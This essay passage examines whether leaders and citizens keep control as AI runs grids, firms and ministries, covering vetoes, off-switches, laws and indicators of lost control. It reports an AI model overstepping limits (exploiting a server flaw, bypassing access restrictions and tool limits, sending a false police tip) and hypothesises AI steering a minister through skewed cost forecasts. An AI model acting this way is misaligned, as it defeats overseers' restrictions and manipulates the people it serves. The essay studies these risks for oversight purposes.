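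Giving every leader a capable AI therefore doesn't guarantee that the AIs will coordinate, but better procedures may fix much of the problem. But the agents were handling routine errands, and a president would have diplomats who would notice an unread message. The scenarios also allowed useful compromises and didn't test parties that distrusted each other, which is the main difficulty in Davidson's scenario.

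The researchers also added a lead agent with no jobs of its own to some of the computing teams. Some leads had sole power to change jobs, and others could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one, at every team size. The success of the advisory leads is encouraging because governments that would never give an outside AI control of their armies might accept a neutral one that could only make recommendations. But the agents on these teams had no reason to suspect that the lead favoured someone else. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, a lead may not be available in systems that arise on their own, and relations between states are such a system.

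### A personal AI for every citizen

Ordinary citizens might have more influence over any agreement if each had an AI that represented them. Davidson suggests that AI systems acting for everyone's political interests could fix many of the problems in overseeing a government. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing such systems. But Kulveit doesn't think they would be enough, because companies and governments will have AI representatives too and can pay for much better ones.

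Citizens who sue a large company today face better lawyers, but a clever citizen with a good case can sometimes outwit them, because the company is limited to the abilities of the best people it employs. If both sides use AI, the citizen may have a cheap model while the company runs an expensive one for much longer on the same problem. Kulveit expects the citizen to lose, though he would like to see experiments on how AI systems of unequal ability bargain.

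AI could also help companies coordinate. A company has to divide its thinking among thousands of employees, who misunderstand one another and pursue their own careers. Kulveit thinks AI systems that all serve the company could share information and plans much more smoothly. This would be harder for citizens' systems, because each would serve a person with different aims. Even if the law gave citizens AI as good as any company's, they might still lose influence because they couldn't act together.

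The argument also applies to some members of the elite. A chief executive can afford an excellent personal AI, but her company can afford a better one, and the two may give conflicting advice about whether she should keep her job. A head of state who commands his government's AI has less to fear than a minister who doesn't. Kulveit proposes a state that aims to empower its citizens, because individual AI systems can't supply the missing coordination. Leaders who expect to control the state's AI have little selfish reason to build such a state, but those who expect to lose out to that AI might want the same protection as everyone else.

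## Whether off-switches and required human approval still work

Leaders who can't agree with their rivals may still hope to control their own AI by keeping a veto over a few decisions. A president could let AI run most of the government but require it to get his consent before starting a war, changing the constitution or rewriting its own instructions. On this view, elites stay in charge as long as they can block the most important decisions, no matter how many others they hand over.

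A lack of vetoes doesn't show whether a leader is powerful or powerless. A veto can influence decisions even when nobody uses it. Members of Congress who expect the president to reject a bill often change it first, and a purchasing AI could drop a supplier that it predicted the chief executive would refuse. But a veto may also go unused because its holder doesn't dare to use it. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne did so in 1708. The king still has the legal power to refuse, but if he used it against the government's wishes, Parliament would probably take it away.

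### What makes a veto usable

A person has a real veto over a decision only under five conditions:

1. She learns of the decision while there is still time to stop it.
2. She understands it well enough to judge whether to stop it.
3. She can stop it, both legally and in practice.
4. She has an alternative, some other way to get the necessary work done.
5. She can bear the cost of stopping.

A veto fails if any of these five conditions is missing, so small weaknesses add up. If each condition held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. In practice, the conditions affect one another. For example, people lose much less by stopping when they have a good alternative.

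### A power grid run by AI

Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid. It decides which plants generate electricity and, in a shortage, which districts go without. It has started cutting off towns with few factories first, because this does the least damage to economic output. The energy minister thinks this is unfair and wants to stop it.

The minister may not learn of a particular cut in time, since grid failures can spread within seconds. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio power company, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour how much trouble their network was in. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. But the minister objects to the policy behind the cuts, and she can learn about that from the news and still prevent the next one.

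To understand the policy, she needs to know which districts lose electricity and what it would cost to share the cuts more evenly, but she doesn't have to follow the AI's calculations. If only the AI can estimate that cost, she has to trust its estimate, so she would be wise to pay for a small team with its own model of the grid.

Stopping an AI that runs a country's power grid requires a switch that works, engineers who will obey the order to use it, and a law that allows the order. It also requires a replacement, because a grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Switching off the system that does this with nothing in its place would black out the country.

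In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Engineers who design a grid around AI might not include manual controls or train staff to use them.

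Whether the minister can afford to stop the AI depends largely on what else could run the grid. In an invented example, the grid supplies 30,000 megawatts, and each megawatt-hour it fails to deliver costs the economy $10,000. A 12-hour national blackout would then cost $3.6 billion. No sensible minister would accept that blackout to end unfair cuts that do $50 million of harm a year. But if an older control system could run the grid for a month, at an extra $2 million a day, while engineers changed the AI's priorities, stopping the AI would cost $60 million and pay for itself in a little over a year.

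### Why a working switch may go unused

In the July 2025 post on permanent disempowerment, GideonF asks how people could permanently lose power even if they knew how to build AI that shuts down when told to. Several of the answers concern the people who control the off-switch.

One obstacle to shutting down an AI is dependence on it, as in a country whose grid has no backup. GideonF adds that people who profit from the AI will lobby to keep it running, and may come to defend it on principle even after it has begun to harm them. They can also spread doubt about whether a shutdown would be safe, as tobacco companies once did about the dangers of smoking.

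People may also lose the skills they would need after a shutdown. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency. Other organisations could do the same. A grid company might run one region without AI for a day every few months to keep its staff in practice and test the backup. The drills would cost money every year and might never prove useful, so a company under pressure would be tempted to cancel them.

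Owners have another reason not to press the off-switch if their rivals will keep running their own AI. GideonF compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player wants the others to shut down their AI so that it can overtake them. Routine review costs a firm a little every day, but a single long shutdown could lose it customers for good. This pressure is weak for a national grid, since customers can't easily move to another one, and very strong for an army at war.

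Finally, the people who share a switch may disagree about who can press it. Suppose nine directors share one. In a normal year, each has a 2 percent chance of wanting to press it by mistake, and in a real emergency, each has a 40 percent chance of recognising the danger in time. If any director can press it alone, they will stop 99 percent of real emergencies but also shut down the company by mistake about once every six years. If five must agree, mistaken shutdowns practically disappear, but they will stop only 27 percent of emergencies. The calculation assumes the directors judge separately, and they would do better if they shared what they know.

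GideonF suggests that directors might remove the off-switch because they fear hackers or each other's mistakes. Others might remove it because they believe the AI has moral standing or have grown attached to it. Users made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o, which suggests that attachment can influence a company.

GideonF doesn't consider an elite permanently disempowered while people could still agree to use an off-switch. The elite has lost effective control for now but might regain it. That becomes less likely as the backup system ages and the people who could run it retire.

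### Human directors

Most large American companies register in Delaware, where the Delaware Code already requires each director to be "a natural person", which excludes AI. In 2014, a venture capital firm said it had given a board seat to Vital, an AI program that assessed drug research, but Vital had no vote. Business Law Today points out that a Delaware company could not have made it a director.

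Delaware law lets directors run a company themselves or have others run it "under the direction of" the board, according to a provision quoted in a ruling by the state judge Laster. Business Law Today advises boards not to delegate their essential management functions or rely solely on AI, but a board can take AI advice on anything. Some states also restrict who can hold the jobs below the board. According to the National Law Review, Nevada requires company officers to be natural persons, but California defines "person" loosely enough that an AI president might conceivably be legal there.

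The Delaware rule lets directors stop a decision, but they wouldn't have time to review each one properly. If each member of a seven-person board worked 250 hours a year, the board would have about one minute for each of the 100,000 large orders in the earlier purchasing example, and no time for anything else. The rule does ensure that shareholders have someone to sue, which gives directors a reason to ask questions, though it is unclear how strong a reason. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and suitable experts, but *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) concludes that the exact effects of AI on directors' decisions and liability remain unknown.

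Legislators could also drop the rule that directors must be human. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, calls it outdated and argues that AI directors could benefit companies in ways that human ones can't. If one state allowed AI directors and its companies did well, other states might follow to avoid losing registrations, which would erode a human veto that competition between firms could not.

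### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, a status that could let it own property or sue to prevent its own shutdown. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that at least nine states have passed or considered one. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's governor signed another in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

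Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Idaho and Utah bar government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. An Ohio bill would also bar AI from acting as a manager.

These laws make it harder for AI to acquire wealth or a right to keep running. They do little about an AI that directs someone else's wealth, because it needs no rights of its own to do that. The minister's grid AI isn't a legal person, but she still couldn't switch it off without a backup.

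A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review's article seems to overstate its objection that they close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. But the possibility of repeal also means that these laws protect human control only as long as legislators support them. Lopsided votes like Oklahoma's suggest that legislators support them for now.

### Human oversight in the European Union

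The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a usable veto. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control. Organisations that use such AI must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so Article 14 would probably apply to at least part of the grid AI's work.

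No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act and, as the law firm Cooley notes, extends its deadlines. Article 14 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade federation Leaseurope.

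Article 14 covers whether the overseer understands the AI and can stop it, and partly covers whether she notices a problem in time. It doesn't require her employer to keep an alternative or ensure that the organisation could survive a shutdown, so stopping the software safely may still be disastrous for everyone who depends on it. The Act also exempts military AI, and the AI an ordinary company uses for purchasing wouldn't normally count as high-risk. The Act therefore protects individuals from bad automated decisions better than it protects leaders from losing control of their organisations.

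### Nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to keep humans in control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use these weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision itself, but their statement didn't mention the information that leads to it. Russia joined neither statement. No inspector checks whether these governments keep their word, and the later talks between Trump and Xi have the same weakness.

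Required approval is safer than an off-switch when the person in charge fails to act. The grid AI carries on unless somebody stops it, whereas a leader who is confused, asleep or undecided prevents a nuclear launch by doing nothing. The danger is that he will approve one by mistake. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once officers had detected and assessed an attack, a president might have less than ten minutes to respond before he lost some of his own missiles.

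On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He could do so because he saw what the system had detected and knew enough to find it odd. If AI had combined the evidence into a single high-confidence warning, he might have seen no reason to doubt it. A government could have AI combine the evidence this way and still keep its promise that a human makes the decision.

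### Stock exchanges and Anthropic

Stock exchanges can still stop trading that is too fast for any person to follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent. Regulators later found that a fund had used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price or time. High-speed traders' programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon recovered. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

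The fall in 2010 was too small to trigger the exchanges' existing halt for the whole stock market. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares and lowered the threshold for the market as a whole. Since 2013, all American exchanges have stopped trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, except in the last part of the trading day. This happened four times in March 2020. A common rule matters because in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Halts can also cause trouble, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

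Anthropic, by contrast, had to notice its problem first. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site suggesting that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

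Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, says that the access will stay off until the company is confident it can monitor its agents, and that the company found these problems in a review it began in July.

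| Condition | Trading halt | Anthropic's suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Learns in time | Computers trigger the halt, so nobody has to notice | No, the false tip had already gone out |
| Understands | Not needed beforehand, and the pause gives people time to investigate | Yes, well enough to act after a review |
| Can stop it | Yes, on every American exchange at once | Yes for future tests, but not for past actions |
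| Has an alternative | Investors can wait for trading to reopen | Probably, since many tests don't need live websites |
| Can bear the cost | Usually, because most halts are short | Yes, since the suspension covered only internal evaluations |

Exchange officials choose the threshold for halting trading while markets are calm, so they don't have to decide under the hardest conditions. Computers apply the threshold, and people get a few minutes to think before trading resumes. Anthropic could use the same method for some risks. If its evaluation software had blocked every form on a police website, the false tip would not have gone out, even with no employee watching.

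But automatic limits work only if the AI respects them. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A leader's veto is also a restriction, so an AI that works around a missing approval can defeat the veto even if it isn't seeking power. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

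Both examples are also fairly easy cases, because stopping did little harm. Anthropic didn't have to cut off paying customers, and investors lost only some time. We can't infer from either case whether a government would switch off an AI that ran its grid or its army. Exchanges also have an index that shows within seconds that something is wrong. A minister who slowly loses her ability to run the grid without AI has no such index. Unless she decides in advance what to measure, she may find out only when she tries to switch the AI off.

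## What observations would tell the outcomes apart

The most obvious measurements wouldn't show whether elites will keep control. Suppose that over the next ten years wages fall, the owners of AI companies grow much richer, and ministries and firms hand most of their decisions to AI. Davidson, who expects elites to stay in control, would predict all of this, because owners who need fewer workers keep more of the income and delegate whatever AI does better. Kulveit and Duvenaud would predict it too, but would expect elites to lose control later. These changes could count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people will keep much of the work.

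Comfort is also a poor guide to whether people have kept their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that they could lose it permanently while staying numerous and prosperous. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that services would probably become cheaper and better at first, and that there might be a long period with little pressure on people to give up more. He expects the frightening phase to begin when land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce again. He also gave an example of an ambiguous statistic. Sexually transmitted diseases could become much rarer because doctors had made a breakthrough or because people were living alone in virtual reality.

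### A minister who approves 990 of 1,000 proposals

Suppose a transport minister approves 990 of the 1,000 proposals that his ministry's AI sends him in a year. He may still be in control, with an AI that has learned what he wants and rarely proposes anything else. Or he may have lost control, and approve the plans because he can't judge them and nobody in the ministry can produce others. Both explanations predict about 990 approvals, so counting approvals can't tell them apart, even over another thousand.

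The ten refusals are more informative. Suppose he refused to close a rural railway line. If trains still run on it three years later and the budget covers repairs, his refusal had an effect. If the AI's next budget left out the repairs and the line closed on safety grounds after eighteen months, he only delayed the closure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals have a lasting effect 90 percent of the time if the AI serves him well, and 30 percent of the time if he is a captive. If nine of the ten last, the evidence favours the good servant by

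(0.9/0.3)⁹ × (0.1/0.7) ≈ 2,800 to 1

If only three of the refusals last, the evidence favours captivity by about 30,000 to 1. The calculation works only if the refusals concern things that matter to the ministry. A captive minister might get his way every time he objected to a station's name. Courtiers have also long included a few bad proposals for the ruler to reject.

His requests for things the AI advised against are even more revealing. Suppose he wants a tram in a declining port city, and the AI forecasts that few people will ride it. An AI that serves him well repeats the warning and then plans the tram as well as it can. In the captive's ministry, the plan arrives late and at twice the price he expected. No engineer on the staff can tell him whether it had to cost that much, so he drops the idea.

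One such case proves little, since the tram may really have been a bad idea. A series of cases would be better evidence. If the AI's cost forecasts are accurate for projects it recommends but 50% above the true cost for projects it opposes, then the AI has been deciding policy through its forecasts.

When a refusal fails, observers also need to find out why. If the president's office overruled the minister about the railway line, he lost to another person, and power may be concentrating in the president's hands. For the case to support the claim that elites lose control too, the president must also have been unable to keep the line open.

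### Being well served and being in control

A minister who gets excellent railways no matter what he says is lucky but not in control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) therefore requires a measure of power to capture a person's influence over outcomes rather than his luck. Some measures fail this test because they track how well a person can expect to do, so someone who does well regardless of his actions would score highly.

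Other measures are based on which outcomes are still possible. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that an outcome can remain possible only because someone else might bring it about. For example, the railway line could stay open, but only if the AI decides to keep it. The paper argues instead for a measure called empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens afterwards.

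In its standard form, empowerment is the most information a person's actions could carry if the person varied them as usefully as possible. If the minister's approval always leads to a plan and his refusal always stops it, his choice settles one yes-or-no question, or one bit. If half his refusals fail, the figure drops to 0.32 bits, and if they all fail it is zero. These figures are maximums, so they don't depend on how often he actually refuses. Calculating from his actual habit of refusing one proposal in a hundred would give only 0.08 bits even if every refusal worked, and a minister who was content with the proposals would look much like one who couldn't stop them.

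Bits don't measure importance, though. A minister who could choose only between red and blue trains would also have one bit. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses empowerment only as a sanity check because the measure leaves out what people can still achieve by their own standards.

### Six indicators

No single number seems likely to tell the outcomes apart, so it would be better to follow several. The table lists what we should expect in the first two outcomes once AI does most of the work, and in the third once AI's spread has levelled off.

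| Indicator | Elites keep control and others lose it | Elites lose control too | Delegation stays limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' refusals | Take effect and last | Fail, or cost too much to repeat | Take effect, and staff can carry out an alternative |
| Time and cost of going back to human operation | Possibly very high | Very high and rising | Low, since people still know the work |
| Who receives and can spend the profits | A few owners, on whatever they like | Owners on paper, but they can't redirect most of the money | Many workers and owners |
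| Spending that no person authorised | Small, and stops when a leader objects | Large, and continues after leaders object | Small, and auditors can trace it |
| Replacing the AI or its supplier | The people at the top can do it | Nobody can, or every replacement behaves the same way | Most organisations can do it |
| Policy when leaders' stated wishes conflict with growth | Follows the leaders | Follows growth | Follows a bargain among leaders, voters and firms |

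How hard it would be to go back to human operation is good evidence of whether delegation has stayed limited. It can't separate the other two outcomes, because even an owner whose AI serves her faithfully may have no human buyers left. She can accept that as long as she can replace the AI with another that obeys her.

Profits alone also don't show that an owner has control. She may receive a billion dollars a year and still control very little if her AI invests all of it and she never tries to use it for anything else. A better test is whether she can spend it on something the AI considers wasteful, such as keeping an unprofitable newspaper running.

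The last indicator is probably the most informative, but it applies only when leaders want something that growth doesn't favour. A president who wants the economy to grow as fast as possible will get his wish under either of the first two outcomes. If he wants to keep a forest where a company plans to build a data centre, whether he succeeds helps us tell those outcomes apart. His AI's advice may also have changed his mind, so it helps to know what he wanted before he asked for it.

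### The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount that AI spends without supervision. All three would rise whether elites kept control or lost it.

AI's share of GDP is also hard to define. National accounts divide most income between labour and capital, so statisticians would have to decide how much of a company's profit to attribute to its AI. If they settled on 60 percent for a whole country, that figure would be the same whether ten families directed everything the AI did or owned it only on paper.

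Duvenaud expects people to manipulate such figures too. For example, if someone tried to measure whether more than 10 percent of GDP goes to humans, he expects that hybrids of AI and humans would claim they deserve to count as human. If they succeeded, the human share could look high even if almost all of it went to machines. He allows that some of these hybrids might deserve the money, which makes the statistic even harder to interpret.

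The share of decisions made by AI depends on what counts as making one. In the transport ministry, the AI made 1,000 decisions if drafting a proposal counts, and none if only signing or rejecting it counts. Counting only the disputed decisions and recording who prevailed would be more useful.

Unsupervised spending comes closest to measuring control, but an investor who lets her AI trade unsupervised still has control if she can stop it and take her money back. Auditors should therefore separately record how much an AI spent after someone with the authority to stop it had objected, and any large amount would be alarming.

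The three measures can still set an upper limit on how much control people have lost to AI. If AI made only 1 percent of a country's major corporate decisions, even counting those that a person merely signed, we could be fairly sure that the country's business leaders hadn't lost control to AI.

As of 2026, researchers have little data on who prevails when people and AI disagree. Most published figures, such as how much code AI writes, measure how much work people delegate to AI. Duvenaud praises the Anthropic Economic Index, which examines what jobs people use the company's models for, and would like other companies to publish more data like it. A public dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

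Outside researchers also have limited access to data on how people use AI. According to Anthropic's *enabling independent research*, they can use analyses that the laboratories publish, which often answer the laboratories' own questions, or public datasets, which overrepresent casual use. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. Even with full access to such data, researchers would lack the cabinet papers and board minutes that record what leaders refused and what happened next.

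Some of Duvenaud's co-authors are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. One of them, Deger Turan, runs the forecasting site Metaculus. They want to turn vague claims about lost influence into questions precise enough for forecasters to bet on. Duvenaud says this is hard because they have to define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

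*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study so far of whether AI disempowers its users, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

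A transcript rarely reveals a user's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking him. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Counting moderate cases and all three kinds of harm, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software development.

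The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had taken actions that they regretted or that didn't reflect their values in 0.018 percent. Some had sent romantic messages written by Claude and later said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

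Leaders may still be at risk despite these low rates. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow a person who delegated a little more every month. Their sample came from consumer accounts, whereas ministries and large firms mostly use AI through business software. The researchers describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

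The definition fits elites badly as well. Suppose the transport minister knows that the AI ignores his refusals, still wants to save the railway line, and keeps refusing to close it. His beliefs are accurate, his values are his own and his actions match them, so by this definition he isn't situationally disempowered, although he can't change anything. A dictator who believes in an imaginary conspiracy would count as disempowered even if an army obeyed him. The researchers were interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they asked only whether a person was empowered within a given situation.

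The study found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If executives react the same way, a survey of their satisfaction with AI could show the highest scores among those who have given up the most power.

### Tests that organisations could run now

A firm could hold reversal drills to find out whether it can still work without AI. The chief executive would announce a date, and for a week people would do all the purchasing. Someone would record how long orders took to resume, what the week cost, and which tasks nobody knew how to do. Staff will prepare for an announced drill, so the result will be close to the best the firm can manage. A good result is therefore only mildly reassuring, but a bad one is strong evidence that the firm depends on AI.

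Repeating the drill would show how much time the firm has left. Suppose it needs three days to restore normal purchasing in the first year and six in the second, and it has enough steel for thirty days. If the recovery time keeps doubling every year, it will exceed thirty days about 3.3 years after the first drill, and the firm will no longer be able to go back before its steel runs out. A firm with thin profits may not want to pay for drills, so regulators would probably have to require them where a failure would hurt many people, as in power grids and payment systems.

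Randomised refusals would test whether a transport minister's veto still works. Each month, a computer would pick a few proposals that the minister was about to approve, and he would refuse them without telling the AI or his officials which refusals were random. A year later, auditors would check whether each plan had stayed stopped or had come back under another name. If all of 60 such refusals held, the auditors could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in twenty refusals of this kind fail. Ordinary refusals are weaker evidence because the minister rejects only proposals he notices, and someone may have planted those proposals for him to reject.

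If each refused project would have brought a net benefit of $50,000, the test's 60 refusals would cost the public $3 million. The minister could reduce the cost by postponing some projects for six months instead of cancelling them. He would also have to exclude anything urgent or dangerous from the test, so he wouldn't learn whether he could stop the AI in an emergency.

Leaders could test an AI's advice more easily. Before consulting it on an important matter, a minister could write down what he wanted and why, and seal the note. After a year, he would compare the notes with what the ministry did. If he had changed his mind in most cases, the AI might have taught him something or talked him out of his aims. To help tell which, he could take half the questions to an AI from another supplier instead. If his opinions shifted in different directions depending on which AI he asked, he would have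 reason to worry.

### What would count against each side

Kulveit and Duvenaud's view would look much weaker if leaders could still change course after firms and governments had delegated almost everything to AI for ten years. We would want to see executives impose aims that cost their firms money without putting them out of business, and presidents stop projects that their AI favoured. It would also count against the view if firms that kept some human oversight held their market share against firms that had dropped it. A few years of success while people still do much of the work would prove less, because leaders would still have employees to fall back on.

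It would cast doubt on Davidson's view if leaders received truthful warnings from their AI, tried together to take back control, and failed even though no AI was seeking power. Even one clear case in a large company would count against it, provided that no shareholder, official or rival faction had caused the failure. If the AI turned out to have been secretly gathering power, the case would instead support Davidson's belief that power-seeking is the greater danger.

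Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise their view if organisations in high-stakes fields removed their human supervisors and had fewer serious accidents as a result. Their view would gain support if firms that tried this kept having to hire people back.

Observers are most likely to be confused if a few leaders keep control and the rest lose it. A minister who fails every test of control might think that AI had taken over, even though the president could have reversed any of the decisions with a phone call. Researchers would therefore have to test people at several levels, including the top, where they are least likely to get permission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* rates human influence over events from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this leaves open how the influence is distributed among people.

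### Whether a warning would come in time

Davidson thinks most of this work can wait until the problem is happening. In a reply to a critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he wrote that "we can see this playing out in real time and respond". He added that if everybody were about to lose everything, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it.

Duvenaud doubts that people would notice themselves losing power. He compares them to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. The meals are equally good evidence that the farmer cares about the turkey and that he is fattening it, and the turkey can't tell which until the day he kills it. Armed forces may have the same difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people had ceded their authority.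 It suggests that studies following the same systems over time might detect the decline earlier.

Even people who noticed might be unable to respond. Duvenaud says humans have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating, and he expects their influence to shrink while AI makes coordination easier. If they lose their influence before they can coordinate well, AIs will do the coordinating instead. If a sudden takeover interrupts this gradual process, as he expects, the last and clearest warnings might never appear.

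How much warning an organisation needs depends on how fast it loses capacity. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in its main model that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, which would halve it in a little over eight years. If a ministry couldn't recover from losing half, and needed five years to train new staff, it would have to start training them within about three years of the decline beginning. The paper also includes rates from 3 to 15 percent. At 3 percent the ministry could wait almost 18 years, and at 15 percent it would already be too late when the decline began.

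Nobody has measured these rates in ministries that rely on AI. The paper takes its 8 percent from older research on how organisations learn, and the studies it cites vary widely. For one study, it gives a skill loss of 10 to 15 percent a month under reliance on AI. At that rate, the loss would exceed 70 percent in a year. Whether it is safe to wait, as Davidson advises, depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth.

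Forecasts might give earlier warning than measurements. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, on language models trained only on text written before a certain date. They could have a model trained on text up to 1930 predict the headlines of 1940, improve their method until the predictions are good, and then use it with a current model to predict 2035. But later information keeps leaking into the old texts, and methods that work for the 1930s may fail if AI speeds up historical change. Duvenaud most wants forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted a particular policy, since these could persuade politicians to take early action that requires sacrifices.

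Davidson's case for waiting is reasonable for expensive remedies, but not for measurement. A firm that holds its first reversal drill in 2032 will learn how long it takes to go back to human buyers, but not whether that time has doubled since 2026.
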